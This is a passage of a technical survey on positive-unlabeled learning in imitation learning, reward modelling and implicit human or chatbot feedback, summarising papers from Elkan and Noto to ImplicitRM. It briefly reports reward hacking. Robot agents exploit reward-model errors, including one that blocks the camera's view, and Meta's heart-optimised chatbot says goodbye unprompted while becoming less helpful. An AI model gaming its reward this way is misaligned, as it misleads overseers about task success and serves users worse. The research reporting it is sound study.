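| Task | Demonstrations | Copying | GAIL | GAIL with oracle filtering | Fake instructions |
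|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 1/64 | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Go to an object | All | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Pick up an object, given its location | 1/64 | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Pick up an object, given its location | All | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Put one object next to another | 1/64 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |
| Put one object next to another | All | 99.9% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 99.3% |

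With 1/64 of the demonstrations, deleting the successes raised GAIL's success rate by about 40 percentage points on every task. According to the paper's text, oracle filtering solved all the tasks with 1/8 of the demonstrations, but the reported result on the third task was only 93.1%.

The last column of the table shows a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. The team replaced the instruction attached to each of the agent's episodes with a different, randomly chosen one, much as RoboReward does with videos. An episode in which the agent walks to the yellow key may be a success under its original instruction, but it is almost certainly a failure if the new instruction is to pick up a box. The classifier receives these mismatched pairs as its negative examples and is never given the agent's episodes with their real instructions, though the policy still receives those instructions.

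The paper reports a gain in sample efficiency of at least an order of magnitude. The method reached 99% on all three tasks with an eighth of the demonstrations, while GAIL did not reach 99% even with all of them. With a 64th of the demonstrations, the method still beat GAIL trained on the full set on two of the three tasks.

Fake instructions have two weaknesses. The classifier's training data doesn't include the agent's attempts at the real instruction, so the agent may find behavior that the classifier scores too highly. The classifier can also identify some negative examples without using the behavior at all, for example when the fake instruction names an object that isn't in the room. The team therefore added a second classifier, trained to distinguish complete demonstrations from ones cut short, and gave the agent the average of the two rewards. With a 64th of the demonstrations, this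 addition raised success from about 90% to between 96% and 99%.

They also tried adding a different second classifier, which didn't use the instruction and separated agent from expert as GAIL does. This brought the false negatives back. With a 64th of the demonstrations, success fell from 90% to 64% on the first task and from 91% to 59% on the third. With an eighth, success hardly changed. False negatives seem to do the most damage when demonstrations are scarce, perhaps because a small set is easier to memorize.

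Changing the instruction works only if the agent has several possible goals, but false negatives can also occur with a single goal. On a task where the instruction was always to go to a red ball, GAIL reached 78.5% with the smallest set and 99.7% with oracle filtering. To handle this case, Żołna's team trained the agent on a version of the task with many goals, which gave 98.9% on the red ball. They also describe an earlier heuristic that works with any number of goals. It drops the agent's highest-scoring states from the negative examples, assuming those are probably successes. This makes the training data depend on the classifier's scores, which may already be wrong.

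### When counting unlabeled examples as negative is harmless

Statisticians and computer scientists had studied the same problem outside reinforcement learning as positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier on known positives and an unlabeled mix of positives and negatives. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialized database. The database listed thousands of positive examples, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't belong. A manual search of a sample of 4,906 unlisted proteins from a general database found 348 that did belong, about 7%.

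They proved that treating the unlabeled examples as negative can leave the ranking intact. Let y = 1 mean that an example is positive and s = 1 that it has a label. Suppose every positive example has the same chance c of receiving a label, whatever its features x. Then

$$p(s=1\mid x) = c \cdot p(y=1\mid x)$$

With c = 0.2, an example that is 90% likely to be positive gets a score of 0.18, and one that is 50% likely gets 0.10. A classifier trained to separate labeled from unlabeled examples underestimates every probability by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Uniform labeling kept actions A and B in the right order in the previous section for the same reason. Dividing by c recovers the true probabilities, and a designer can estimate c as the classifier's average score on labeled examples held out from training. In a synthetic test with a true c of 0.2, Elkan and Noto got an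 estimate of 0.193 from a validation set with 20 labeled examples.

A similar result holds for GAIL. If the agent's successes look like the expert's, the ideal classifier outputs

$$D = \frac{P}{P+q}$$

where P is the probability that an attempt with these features is a success. D rises with P, so better behavior still gets a higher reward. For a certain success, P = 1 and the formula gives the 1/(1 + q) of the earlier example.

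GAIL can still fail because the conditions for this result rarely hold. The formula assumes that the classifier outputs correct probabilities, but a network that has memorized the demonstrations doesn't. It also assumes that the demonstrations are a random sample of all successes, whereas an expert's successes are usually smoother than a learner's.

Even a correct ranking may not be enough, because reinforcement learning adds up rewards. At q = 0.1, an attempt with a 50% chance of being a success earns 1.79, a certain success earns 2.40, and a certain failure earns 0. Two uncertain attempts earn 3.58, while one certain success and one certain failure earn 2.40, even though both pairs contain one success on average.

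### Measuring the loss on failures without any failures

Later work in positive-unlabeled learning corrects the classifier's loss itself, without finding out which unlabeled examples are positive. It starts from the fact that unlabeled data is a mixture:

$$p_U(x) = \eta\, p_P(x) + (1-\eta)\, p_N(x)$$

Here p_P and p_N are the distributions of positive and negative examples, and η is the class prior, the share of unlabeled examples that are in fact positive. Write R with a subscript for the data (P, N or U) and a superscript for the label that the loss treats as correct (1 for positive, 0 for negative). With examples of both classes, the classifier would minimize

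$$R = \eta R_P^{1} + (1-\eta) R_N^{0}$$

Nobody can compute the last term without negative examples. But averaging the loss over the mixture gives

$$R_U^{0} = \eta R_P^{0} + (1-\eta) R_N^{0}$$

and solving this for the unknown term gives a loss that needs only positive and unlabeled data:

$$R = \eta R_P^{1} + \big(R_U^{0} - \eta R_P^{0}\big)$$

The first term in the parentheses is the loss from counting every unlabeled example as negative. The second term, estimated from the known positives, removes the hidden positives' contribution to that loss.

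Suppose the class prior is 0.3. Counting the unlabeled examples as negative gives an average loss of 0.9, and counting the known positives as negative gives 2.0. The negatives then contribute 0.9 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.3 to the loss.

If training continues and the loss on the known positives rises to 3.5, the estimate becomes 0.9 − 0.3 × 3.5 = −0.15, which is impossible because no example can have a negative loss. This happens when a network memorizes the known positives. Under the logarithmic loss, 2.0 corresponds to a classifier that is about 86% sure they are positive, and 3.5 to one that is about 97% sure. Memorizing them doesn't help the network recognize the hidden positives, so the loss on the unlabeled data barely changes. The estimated total can therefore keep falling while the classifier gets worse.

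Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this by setting negative estimates to zero:

$$\tilde R = \eta R_P^{1} + \max\big\{0,\; R_U^{0} - \eta R_P^{0}\big\}$$

In the example, −0.15 becomes 0, so the classifier can't lower its loss further by memorizing. When the estimate for a batch of training data is negative, their algorithm also takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorization.

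In one experiment, a network was trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. With the uncorrected loss, the training loss fell below zero while the error on new digits rose. The non-negative version ended with the lowest error, beating a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with correct labels. It also stopped the overfitting in every larger test, across four datasets.

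### Treating the agent's behavior as unlabeled

Xu and Denil brought this correction to GAIL. They argue that the classifier should separate success from failure, not expert from agent. The demonstrations are then the known positives, and the agent's behavior is an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. With E for expert data and A for agent data, the classifier minimizes

$$\eta R_E^{1} + \max\big\{-\beta,\; R_A^{0} - \eta R_E^{0}\big\}$$

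where β ≥ 0 allows the estimate for a single batch to fall slightly below zero by chance. (The paper also writes this loss out with logarithms, and that version appears to swap the expert and agent data inside the maximum.)

They tested it on three simulated tasks. A two-legged robot had to walk, and a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The classifier received only camera images, with 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. They ran each method five times.

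The correction mattered most on the harder tasks. On walking, every method came close to the expert's performance, including plain GAIL. On lifting, the corrected version learned much faster than a heavily regularized GAIL and finished near the expert's level. On stacking, GAIL's classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected version did far better, though it didn't reach the best possible performance.

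The scores also changed as the theory predicts. On the lifting task, the corrected classifier still classified held-out expert demonstrations as successes and gave recorded failures scores near zero. In another test, the team changed the shape of the irrelevant objects on the table, so any classifier could have used those objects to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's attempts. The corrected version again did better than GAIL.

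### Using the same classifier to check a reward model

In the second use, people or a program have already rated some states, and a reward model r̂ has learned from the ratings. As in offline training, the agent may exploit rewards the model has overestimated.

Xu and Denil train a classifier D to recognize states where the reward model is reliable. The rated states are the known positives, since the model fits them well. The agent's own states are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, so they are unlabeled. The agent receives

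$$r(s) = \begin{cases}\hat r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The predicted rewards are never negative, so the default of 0 is the lowest possible value. It applies only to states the classifier judges to be unlike the rated ones.

The training data were recordings from every stage of an agent's learning, from random movement to mastery, together with the true rewards. The experiments compared three ways of using the reward model: with no classifier, with an ordinary classifier that counts all the agent's states as negative, and with the non-negative positive-unlabeled classifier. On the lifting task, the reward model overestimated the agent's rewards without a classifier and underestimated them with the ordinary one. Only the positive-unlabeled classifier led to performance comparable to training on the true reward. On the stacking task, the agents trained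 with the two classifiers progressed equally at first, but the one with the ordinary classifier then stalled and got worse, while the one with the positive-unlabeled classifier reached the best performance.

Without a classifier, the agents exploited errors in the reward model. The walking robot stood still in a walking pose. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object but kept earning a high reward because the gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. In each case, the positive-unlabeled classifier reduced the reward when the images stopped looking like the rated ones.

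### A fixed class prior for a changing agent

The correction needs a value for η, but the share of successes in the agent's data changes as the agent learns. Xu and Denil kept η fixed during training and chose it by trial and error. For imitation, they used 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. On lifting, lower values made the classifier reject everything, including held-out demonstrations, and higher values made it accept everything, including failures.

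The formula explains this pattern. Let q be the true share of successes and η the value the designer enters for it. If η is no higher than q, the ideal classifier assigns D = η/q to behavior that is certainly successful. When q = 0.9, entering the correct value gives D = 1, entering 0.5 gives 0.56, and entering 0.1 gives 0.11. Plain GAIL gives 0.53, so correcting with a value that is much too low is worse than not correcting at all. If η is higher than q, the formula subtracts more successes than the data contains, and the classifier can reduce its loss by accepting failures.

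A fixed η is therefore likely to be too high early in training and may be too low at the end. The replay buffer reduces this problem because it keeps old failures, so its share of successes rises more slowly than the agent's current success rate.

On the lifting task, the classifier labeled a growing share of the agent's behavior as successful during training, ending close to 0.5, the chosen value of η. Xu and Denil take this as a sign that the method works, but it is weak evidence because the loss itself pushes the classifier to accept about that share of the unlabeled data. They also note that η determines roughly how many examples the classifier accepts, but which ones it accepts depends on how the network generalizes.

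Kiryo and colleagues tested how much a wrong class prior matters by using values up to 20% too low or too high. On the handwritten digits, values that were too low hurt more than values that were too high. On the other three datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high did best. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a higher value counteracts memorization. These tests cover a narrow range, though, whereas an agent's success rate can go from near zero to near one.

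### From fixed recordings to weighted copying

Researchers have also used positive-unlabeled learning offline, where the agent has a few demonstrations and a large archive of unlabeled recordings. The proportion of positive examples in the archive (the class prior) is fixed but unknown.

ORIL (Żołna et al., 2020) trains a reward model on the demonstrations and the archive with a positive-unlabeled loss, then runs offline reinforcement learning with its rewards. According to *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023), ORIL uses the uncorrected loss, which can go negative. DWBC (2022) copies the recorded actions without using a critic, and gives more weight to those its classifier rates as expert-like. It alternates between training the classifier and training the policy, and each takes the other's output as an input.

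Yan and colleagues propose TAILO, which needs only the states of the demonstrations and not the actions. It works in five steps:

1. Train a first classifier with the non-negative loss, using the demonstrations as positives and the archive as unlabeled data.
2. Score every archived trajectory by its average classifier output, and keep the lowest-scoring 80% as "safe" negatives.
3. Train a second classifier to separate the demonstrations from the safe negatives. If the same kind of robot produced both, use the ordinary loss.
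4. Give each archived step a weight that depends on the scores of all the states that follow it.
5. Train the policy to copy the archived actions according to those weights.

The weight of step i is

$$W_i = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^{\,j} \exp\big(\alpha R(s_{i+j})\big), \qquad R(s) = \log\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}$$

where α controls how strongly the method favors high-scoring states. A step can therefore have a large weight without looking expert-like itself, as long as it leads to states that do. The method picks out the worst trajectories but not the best ones, because a recording with one useful stretch may have only a mediocre average.

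TAILO depends less on the class prior than Xu and Denil's method does. Yan's team used η = 0.2 in every experiment. In one set of tests, the archive contained 40,000 expert steps and a million random ones, so the true prior was about 4%, yet TAILO still beat the other methods on all four walking and running robots. The first classifier only has to identify recordings that are clearly bad, which it can do even with the wrong prior.

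TAILO differs from ORIL in its definition of R, its positive-unlabeled technique and how it obtains the policy. In the same paper's experiments, all three changes improved performance, but the new way of obtaining the policy helped most and the positive-unlabeled technique helped least.

*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of the labels more cleanly. Its method, ROIDA, trains a classifier with the non-negative loss and copies archived actions that score above a threshold. It also trains a critic on the whole archive, using the classifier's scores as rewards, so the agent can still learn from poor recordings how to get back to states the expert visited. The team gave each agent five demonstrations and an archive of 1,000 random recordings with zero, three or five more expert recordings mixed in. The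 scores below are averages over the three archives.

| Robot | Copying the demonstrations only | ORIL | DWBC | ROIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.2 | 12.5 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 8.7 | 2.3 | 15.4 | 19.8 |
| Walker | 103.1 | 3.8 | 107.5 | 108.7 |
| Ant | 58.8 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 73.3 |

Allowing for hidden successes is not enough to make a method work. ORIL allows for them, but it did worse than copying five demonstrations and ignoring the archive. Yan and colleagues also found that ORIL often diverged in their tests.

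Ghosh's team then retrained ROIDA with an ordinary classifier that counts the whole archive as negative. With no expert recordings hidden in the archive, the ordinary classifier scored almost the same on three robots and higher on the fourth. Positive-unlabeled learning scored 4.9 points higher on average with three hidden recordings and 6.4 points higher with five, and it was ahead in all eight of these comparisons. Each difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but together they fit the theory, because the correction helped only when the archive contained good behavior for the ordinary classifier to mislabel. The gains are also far smaller than the 40 points that oracle filtering added in BabyAI, where a successful agent keeps adding false negatives to the training data.

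### What the data cannot determine

In Elkan and Noto's main setting, where a single random sample contains both the labeled and the unlabeled examples, a designer can estimate the class prior from the data instead of guessing it. But Elkan and Noto point out that the data can't identify the prior when the labeled positives come from a separate source, as demonstrations do.

Suppose 30% of an agent's behavior looks exactly like the expert's. Perhaps all of that 30% is successful. But it could also be that only 20% of the behavior is successful and the other 10% consists of failures that look the same to the classifier, such as an arm that reaches for a cube correctly and drops it later. The data would be identical in both cases, so it only sets an upper limit of 30% on the prior η. Narrowing η further requires an assumption, for instance that some successes look unlike any failure. Xu and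 Denil suggest updating an estimate of η during training, but they leave this to future work. They chose η by trial and error, which requires some way to measure whether the resulting agent succeeds.

The correction also assumes that hidden successes look like the demonstrations. It subtracts a term computed only from the expert's data, so it can't compensate for a good method the expert never demonstrated. When such a method exists, what positive-unlabeled learning calls the labeling propensity (the probability that a given example receives a label) varies across successes, and Elkan and Noto's ranking result no longer holds.

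Recent work addresses some of these difficulties for classifiers in general. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) considers the case where the labeled positives are a biased sample. Earlier methods either estimate each example's propensity or make restrictive assumptions about how positives get their labels, while this paper makes a more general assumption. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a new non-negative loss for data in which one class is much rarer than the other and some hidden positives are hard to separate from the negatives. An agent early in training produces such data, with few successes among many near misses.

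Sometimes the demonstrations are the less reliable data, as when only an unknown share of them is good. Wang, Du and Xu (2023) address this case in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They reverse the roles by treating the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture and the agent's behavior as the known class. Early in training the agent performs poorly, so the demonstrations that resemble its behavior are probably the poor ones. The classifier learns to score those lower, which leaves the better demonstrations as the target. The target changes as the agent improves. This method goes back to counting everything the agent does as negative, but it uses that label to push the agent away from its current behavior and toward demonstrations it can't yet match.

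## What a missing human rating means

No human judge saw most of the unlabeled behavior discussed so far. When a person does watch the agent and gives no rating, that silence can be informative. Silence suggests bad behavior if it comes from a dog trainer who gives treats for good behavior and ignores bad behavior, but good behavior if it comes from a driving instructor who speaks up only to correct mistakes. If the instructor has stopped paying attention, it means nothing. A low default for unrated behavior therefore suits only feedback like the dog trainer's.

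### The same silence from two trainers

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built an algorithm called Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) around this idea. It assumes that a trainer judges each action as correct or incorrect, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She then either responds or stays silent. The probability of silence is μ⁺ if she thinks the action was correct and μ⁻ if she thinks it was incorrect. This gives

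$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^+ + \varepsilon\,\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\,\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^-$$

A reward-focused trainer has a low μ⁺ (the probability of silence after a right action) and a high μ⁻ (the probability of silence after a wrong action), and a punishment-focused trainer has the reverse. A balanced trainer usually responds to both right and wrong actions. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so the learner can ignore it.

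SABL starts by considering every action equally likely to be the right one and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose there are four possible actions, the trainer makes mistakes 5% of the time, and she stays silent after the agent's first action. For a reward-focused trainer, the probability that the action was correct falls from 25% to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.14}{0.25 \times 0.14 + 0.75 \times 0.86} = 0.05$$

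| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance of silence if correct | Chance of silence if incorrect | Probability of correct after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 67% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |

Silence from either of the first two trainers changes the odds by a factor of about 6, but in opposite directions. An explicit reward or punishment changes them by a factor of 19, so two silences from the same trainer are stronger evidence than one explicit response.

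### Inferring the trainer's strategy

A learner rarely knows μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, so Loftin's team developed a second algorithm, I-SABL, which infers them from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. If a trainer rewards the right action in those situations and stays silent after the wrong ones, she is probably reward-focused, and her silence in other situations probably means the action was wrong.

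I-SABL alternates between two steps. It works out how well each possible strategy fits the feedback, given its current guess about the right actions, and then revises that guess. For each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,(h^+ - h^-) + \beta\,h^0$$

where h⁺, h⁻ and h⁰ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed the action. The weight β is negative if the trainer seems reward-focused and positive if she seems punishment-focused. If the algorithm were certain that it faced the reward-focused trainer in the table, each silence would count as about 0.6 of a punishment.

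The team tested both algorithms in online studies where people taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Of the 227 training sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 were balanced, 6 were punishment-focused, and 3 had little feedback. Treating silence as a sign of bad behavior would have suited the reward-focused sessions, which made up just over half of the total.

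Many of these volunteers came from dog-training communities, where trainers commonly reward good behavior and ignore bad behavior. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) gave the same task to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 519 sessions they report from the first three of these studies, 446 were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. Whether the workers trained a dog or a robot made no significant difference.

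In the first volunteer study, the agent learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that average rewards and punishments as numbers. SABL was set to assume a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence, so this result does not show the value of interpreting it. In the second study, which is a better test of that, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, and I-SABL also needed significantly fewer steps. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the task right, probably because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer a strategy. Only 26 people completed a session in this study.

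Experiments with simulated trainers show what happens when the learner assumes the wrong strategy. In a grid world, the learner had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated trainer | Silence read as bad | Silence read as good | Silence ignored | Strategy inferred (I-SABL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 65 | Usually failed | 153 | 69 |
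| Punishment-focused | Usually failed | 51 | 191 | 76 |
| Balanced | 67 | 66 | 47 | 44 |

Treating silence as bad more than halved the learning time with a reward-focused trainer but prevented learning in most runs with a punishment-focused one. I-SABL was nearly as fast as an algorithm given the trainer's strategy from the start, though these trainers exactly matched I-SABL's model of how trainers behave.

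Real trainers sometimes change strategy, which neither algorithm allows for. In about 15% of sessions in the first study, the trainer used different strategies in the first and second halves. One participant rewarded every correct move at first, then only some of them once the dog had improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. Early on, silence from this trainer meant the dog had made a mistake, but later it was less informative because it could also follow a correct move.

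### Telling teachers what silence means

Perhaps a designer could tell people how the agent will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Their 26 volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, the volunteers stayed silent 30% of the time.

A learning agent then used these judgments to help it choose actions, along with the rewards from the game itself. It estimated the probability that an action was good as

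$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\delta}}{C^{\delta} + (1-C)^{\delta}}$$

where δ is the number of positive judgments minus the number of negative ones, and C = 0.7 is the assumed accuracy of a judgment. An action with no judgments gets 50%. If silence counts as one positive judgment, this becomes 70%, and if it counts as one negative judgment, 30%.

The volunteers first judged two videos without being told how Pac-Man would interpret silence. Half were then told that silence would mean Pac-Man had made no mistake, and the other half that it would mean Pac-Man could have done better. Both groups judged the same videos again, mirrored to look different. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

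| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance on silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Neither instruction improved on giving no guidance, and telling people that silence meant approval clearly made their feedback less useful. Of the ways tested for the agent to interpret silence, treating it as good worked best, even for teachers who had been told it would mean bad.

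This doesn't prove that people are silent when they approve. Reading silence as good may have helped simply because most of the recorded actions were reasonable, as Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge. The recorded games included some wins, while a random player almost always dies, and the agent did significantly better when the team labeled every recorded action as good than when they labeled every one as bad.

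The human teachers also beat the simulated one, an oracle built from a single policy that always won. The oracle criticized any action that differed from that policy, even one that was part of another way to win, whereas people could approve of several good strategies. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation with simulated teachers in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* and got mixed results. In a grid world with pits, the agent took 177 episodes to reach optimal performance with a teacher that approved every optimal policy, but 109 with one that approved only a risky policy, because the narrower feedback limited exploration. In a larger grid world with wide corridors, the agent learned slowest from a teacher that approved only one path.

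A teacher may also give no rating because they aren't watching. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) describes a robot that tries unfamiliar actions while someone is watching and otherwise prefers actions people have approved. In simulation, this raised the total reward by 44% over ordinary policy shaping when the teacher watched 20 of 100 episodes, but by only 6% when the teacher watched throughout. In a test with a real robot and ten people, the differences were not significant. The researchers told the robot when someone was watching, which a robot in a home would have to work out for itself.

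### Users who rarely respond

People who use a chatbot are not trying to train it, so their silence is harder to interpret. Designers of recommender systems faced this problem earlier, because viewers and shoppers seldom rate what they choose. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) recorded a preference of 0 for every television program a household hadn't watched, but gave those zeros less weight in training than the records of programs it had watched. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (2009) trains a model to rank the items a user chose above those the user didn't.

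Explicit ratings of chatbots are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined about 36,000 responses from Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, and found that users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 0.6% of them. The users who respond are not a random sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users respond more often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that these ratings may overrepresent both very good and very bad interactions.

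When users rate answers this rarely, a missing rating is almost no evidence of an answer's quality. Suppose 80% of answers are good, and users rate 0.5% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. Half of the rated answers are then bad, which makes the chatbot look much worse than it is. Among the unrated answers, 80.2% are good, almost the same share as among all answers, so labeling them all as bad would be wrong about four times out of five.

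Meta has treated missing reactions as negative labels on a large scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations with Meta's chatbot, labeling an answer 1 if the user had given it a "Love" (heart) reaction and 0 otherwise. Only about 0.1% of answers get this reaction, so they raised the share of positive examples in the training data to 10%.

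The model predicts how likely an answer is to get a heart, and across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. Elkan and Noto's ranking result implies that a higher score would also mean a better answer if every good answer were equally likely to get a heart. But hearts are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them when saying goodbye. Users rarely react positively to a refusal, even a justified one, so the model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward instead.

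The team then trained chatbots on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and heart rewards and tested them on real users, with at least a million prompts per version. The version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more hearts, or about 28 extra per 100,000 answers, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye when the user had given no sign of leaving. A version with a third of that weight got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

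### Splitting the silence into three groups

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM that tries to separate what users like from how readily they respond. Using copying as the example, they write the observed signal as

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on a good answer. A copy (Y = 1) requires both. The probability that T = 1 is the labeling propensity, and it varies with the situation. People may copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation.

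An uncopied answer can belong to any of three hidden groups. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that a user likes an answer, and the propensity is 0.9 for a factual question and 0.3 for casual conversation. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the probabilities are as follows.

| Hidden group | Factual question | Casual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it, but not inclined to copy | 13% | 51% |
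| Disliked it, but would have copied a good answer | 78% | 15% |
| Disliked it, and not inclined to copy anyway | 9% | 34% |

When a user doesn't rate the factual answer, the probability that they liked it falls from 60% to 13%. In casual conversation, it falls only to 51%.

ImplicitRM adds two small networks to a frozen language model, one to estimate preference and the other to estimate propensity. At each training step, it calculates the group probabilities from the current estimates. Both networks are then trained toward 1 for a copied answer. For an uncopied answer, the preference network's target is the probability in the first row, instead of the 0 that the low default would use, and the propensity network's target is the probability in the second row.

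The table compares how well three methods recovered the true preferences in three datasets. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The middle column shows the results for Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative method, which assumes a uniform propensity.

| Dataset | Silence treated as negative | Non-negative positive-unlabeled learning | ImplicitRM |
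|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.467 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.647 | 0.787 |

On the first two datasets, the older method achieved more than four fifths of the improvement. ImplicitRM's advantage over it was larger on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the preference to predict is how safe an answer is.

Treating missing ratings as low hurt performance most when users seldom gave feedback. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than this default's when 10% of good answers received feedback, but only 0.10 higher when 90% did.

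Wang's team also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models, and another AI system scored the safety of their responses to harmful requests. For the larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, replacing the low default with ImplicitRM raised the safety score from 0.838 to 0.926 on HarmBench, from 0.901 to 0.971 on StrongReject, and from 0.765 to 0.883 on WildGuardMix. Refusals counted as safe, and the team didn't report whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

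### What the simulated silence tests

Wang's team simulated the missing feedback in these experiments. They started with datasets of explicit ratings and split the ratings into good and bad at the median. Their simulated user acted on every good answer and half of the bad ones. The team then randomly hid the signals from some good answers to reach the desired response rate.

Under this procedure, every good answer is equally likely to keep its signal, whatever its content. By Elkan and Noto's result, the low default should therefore shrink every score by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. This shrinkage greatly lowers R², so the low R² values exaggerate how badly the low default would rank answers. The experiments also don't test whether ImplicitRM can handle uneven propensities, which is its main purpose.

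The gains in safety scores are harder to attribute to a constant factor, because the training algorithm, GRPO, normally cancels one when it compares each answer with others to the same prompt and divides the differences by their spread. The gains suggest that ImplicitRM also ordered some answers better, perhaps because it worked better with limited data.

The result might also differ with real users. The simulated user in the safety experiment likes safe answers and responds to them as readily as to any other good answer, but Meta's users seldom reacted positively to refusals. A reward model can't distinguish, from those reactions alone, between users who disliked the refusals and users who just had no reason to send a heart.

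### Preference or propensity?

The same ambiguity applies to every answer, because the data determine only the share of users who like it multiplied by the share of those users who copy it. If users copy an answer 18% of the time, perhaps 60% like it and 30% of those copy it, or perhaps 30% like it and 60% of those copy it.

Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, predicted which patients would eventually get a diagnosis, using records that stop too early for some of them. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In their main simulation, treating undiagnosed patients as negative gave an AUC of 0.81. Estimating outcome and propensity together, with every feature available to both models, gave only 0.57. When the propensity model could use only the features that truly affected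 labeling, the AUC rose to 0.90, as good as training on the true outcomes.

The unrestricted method failed because its two models could swap roles, with the propensity model learning the outcome. When labeling didn't depend on the patients' features, the method's AUC fell to 0.24, worse than guessing, while treating undiagnosed patients as negative reached 0.90. If nothing distinguishes the two models, trying to correct for uneven labeling can therefore do more harm than assigning low ratings by default.

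ImplicitRM seems vulnerable to this problem. Its preference and propensity networks have the same inputs, the same design and mirror-image training rules. If they began with identical weights, they would stay identical, and both would move toward the square root of the copy rate, which is 0.42 for an answer copied 18% of the time. That is closer to 1 than the low default's 0.18, so R² could improve on good answers even if the method didn't separate preference from propensity. In practice the networks start with different random weights, but those weights don't determine which network should learn preference. Wang's team proves that the training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but the symmetry between the networks gives reason to doubt that they are.

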